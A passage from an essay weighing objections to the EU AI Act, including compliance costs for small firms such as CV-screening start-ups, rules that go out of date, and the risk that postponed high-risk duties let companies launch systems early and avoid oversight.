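Cost is the most serious objection. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the European Commission, now thinks it assumes "a one-size-fits-all level of responsibility", which favours large companies with money to spend (Brighteye, *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*). The Act offers small firms simpler documentation and lower maximum fines, but a CV-screening start-up with 12 employees still has to meet most of the same requirements as a multinational. The Good Lobby points out that big technology companies can afford lawyers and consultants to guide them through complex rules.

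Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* goes further and blames the Act for widening Europe's technological gap. US companies produced 40 large foundation models in a year, compared with 15 in China and three in the EU. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, so they can explain very little of that difference.

Detailed rules also become outdated quickly. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. They then changed the timetable for the high-risk duties before those duties had taken effect. In *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky argues that governments are regulating AI before they understand it and that existing laws may already cover many of the risks. He is partly right about hiring,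 since discrimination is already illegal. But applicants who never learn that software ranked them are unlikely to sue, and the Act's requirements for notices and logs would give them information they could use.

Neither set of interview notes includes a reply from Gennai to these objections, but others have answered them. The European commissioner Magnus Brunner told Axios that the Act's guardrails are needed to build trust, though he gave no evidence that trust has increased. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* offers a better answer by proposing more precise rules, with clear responsibilities and consistent procedures. Much of the expense comes from uncertainty about what the law requires, which vaguer principles would increase.

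Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that postponement gives companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems before the duties begin. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design may never have to meet the high-risk requirements for it.
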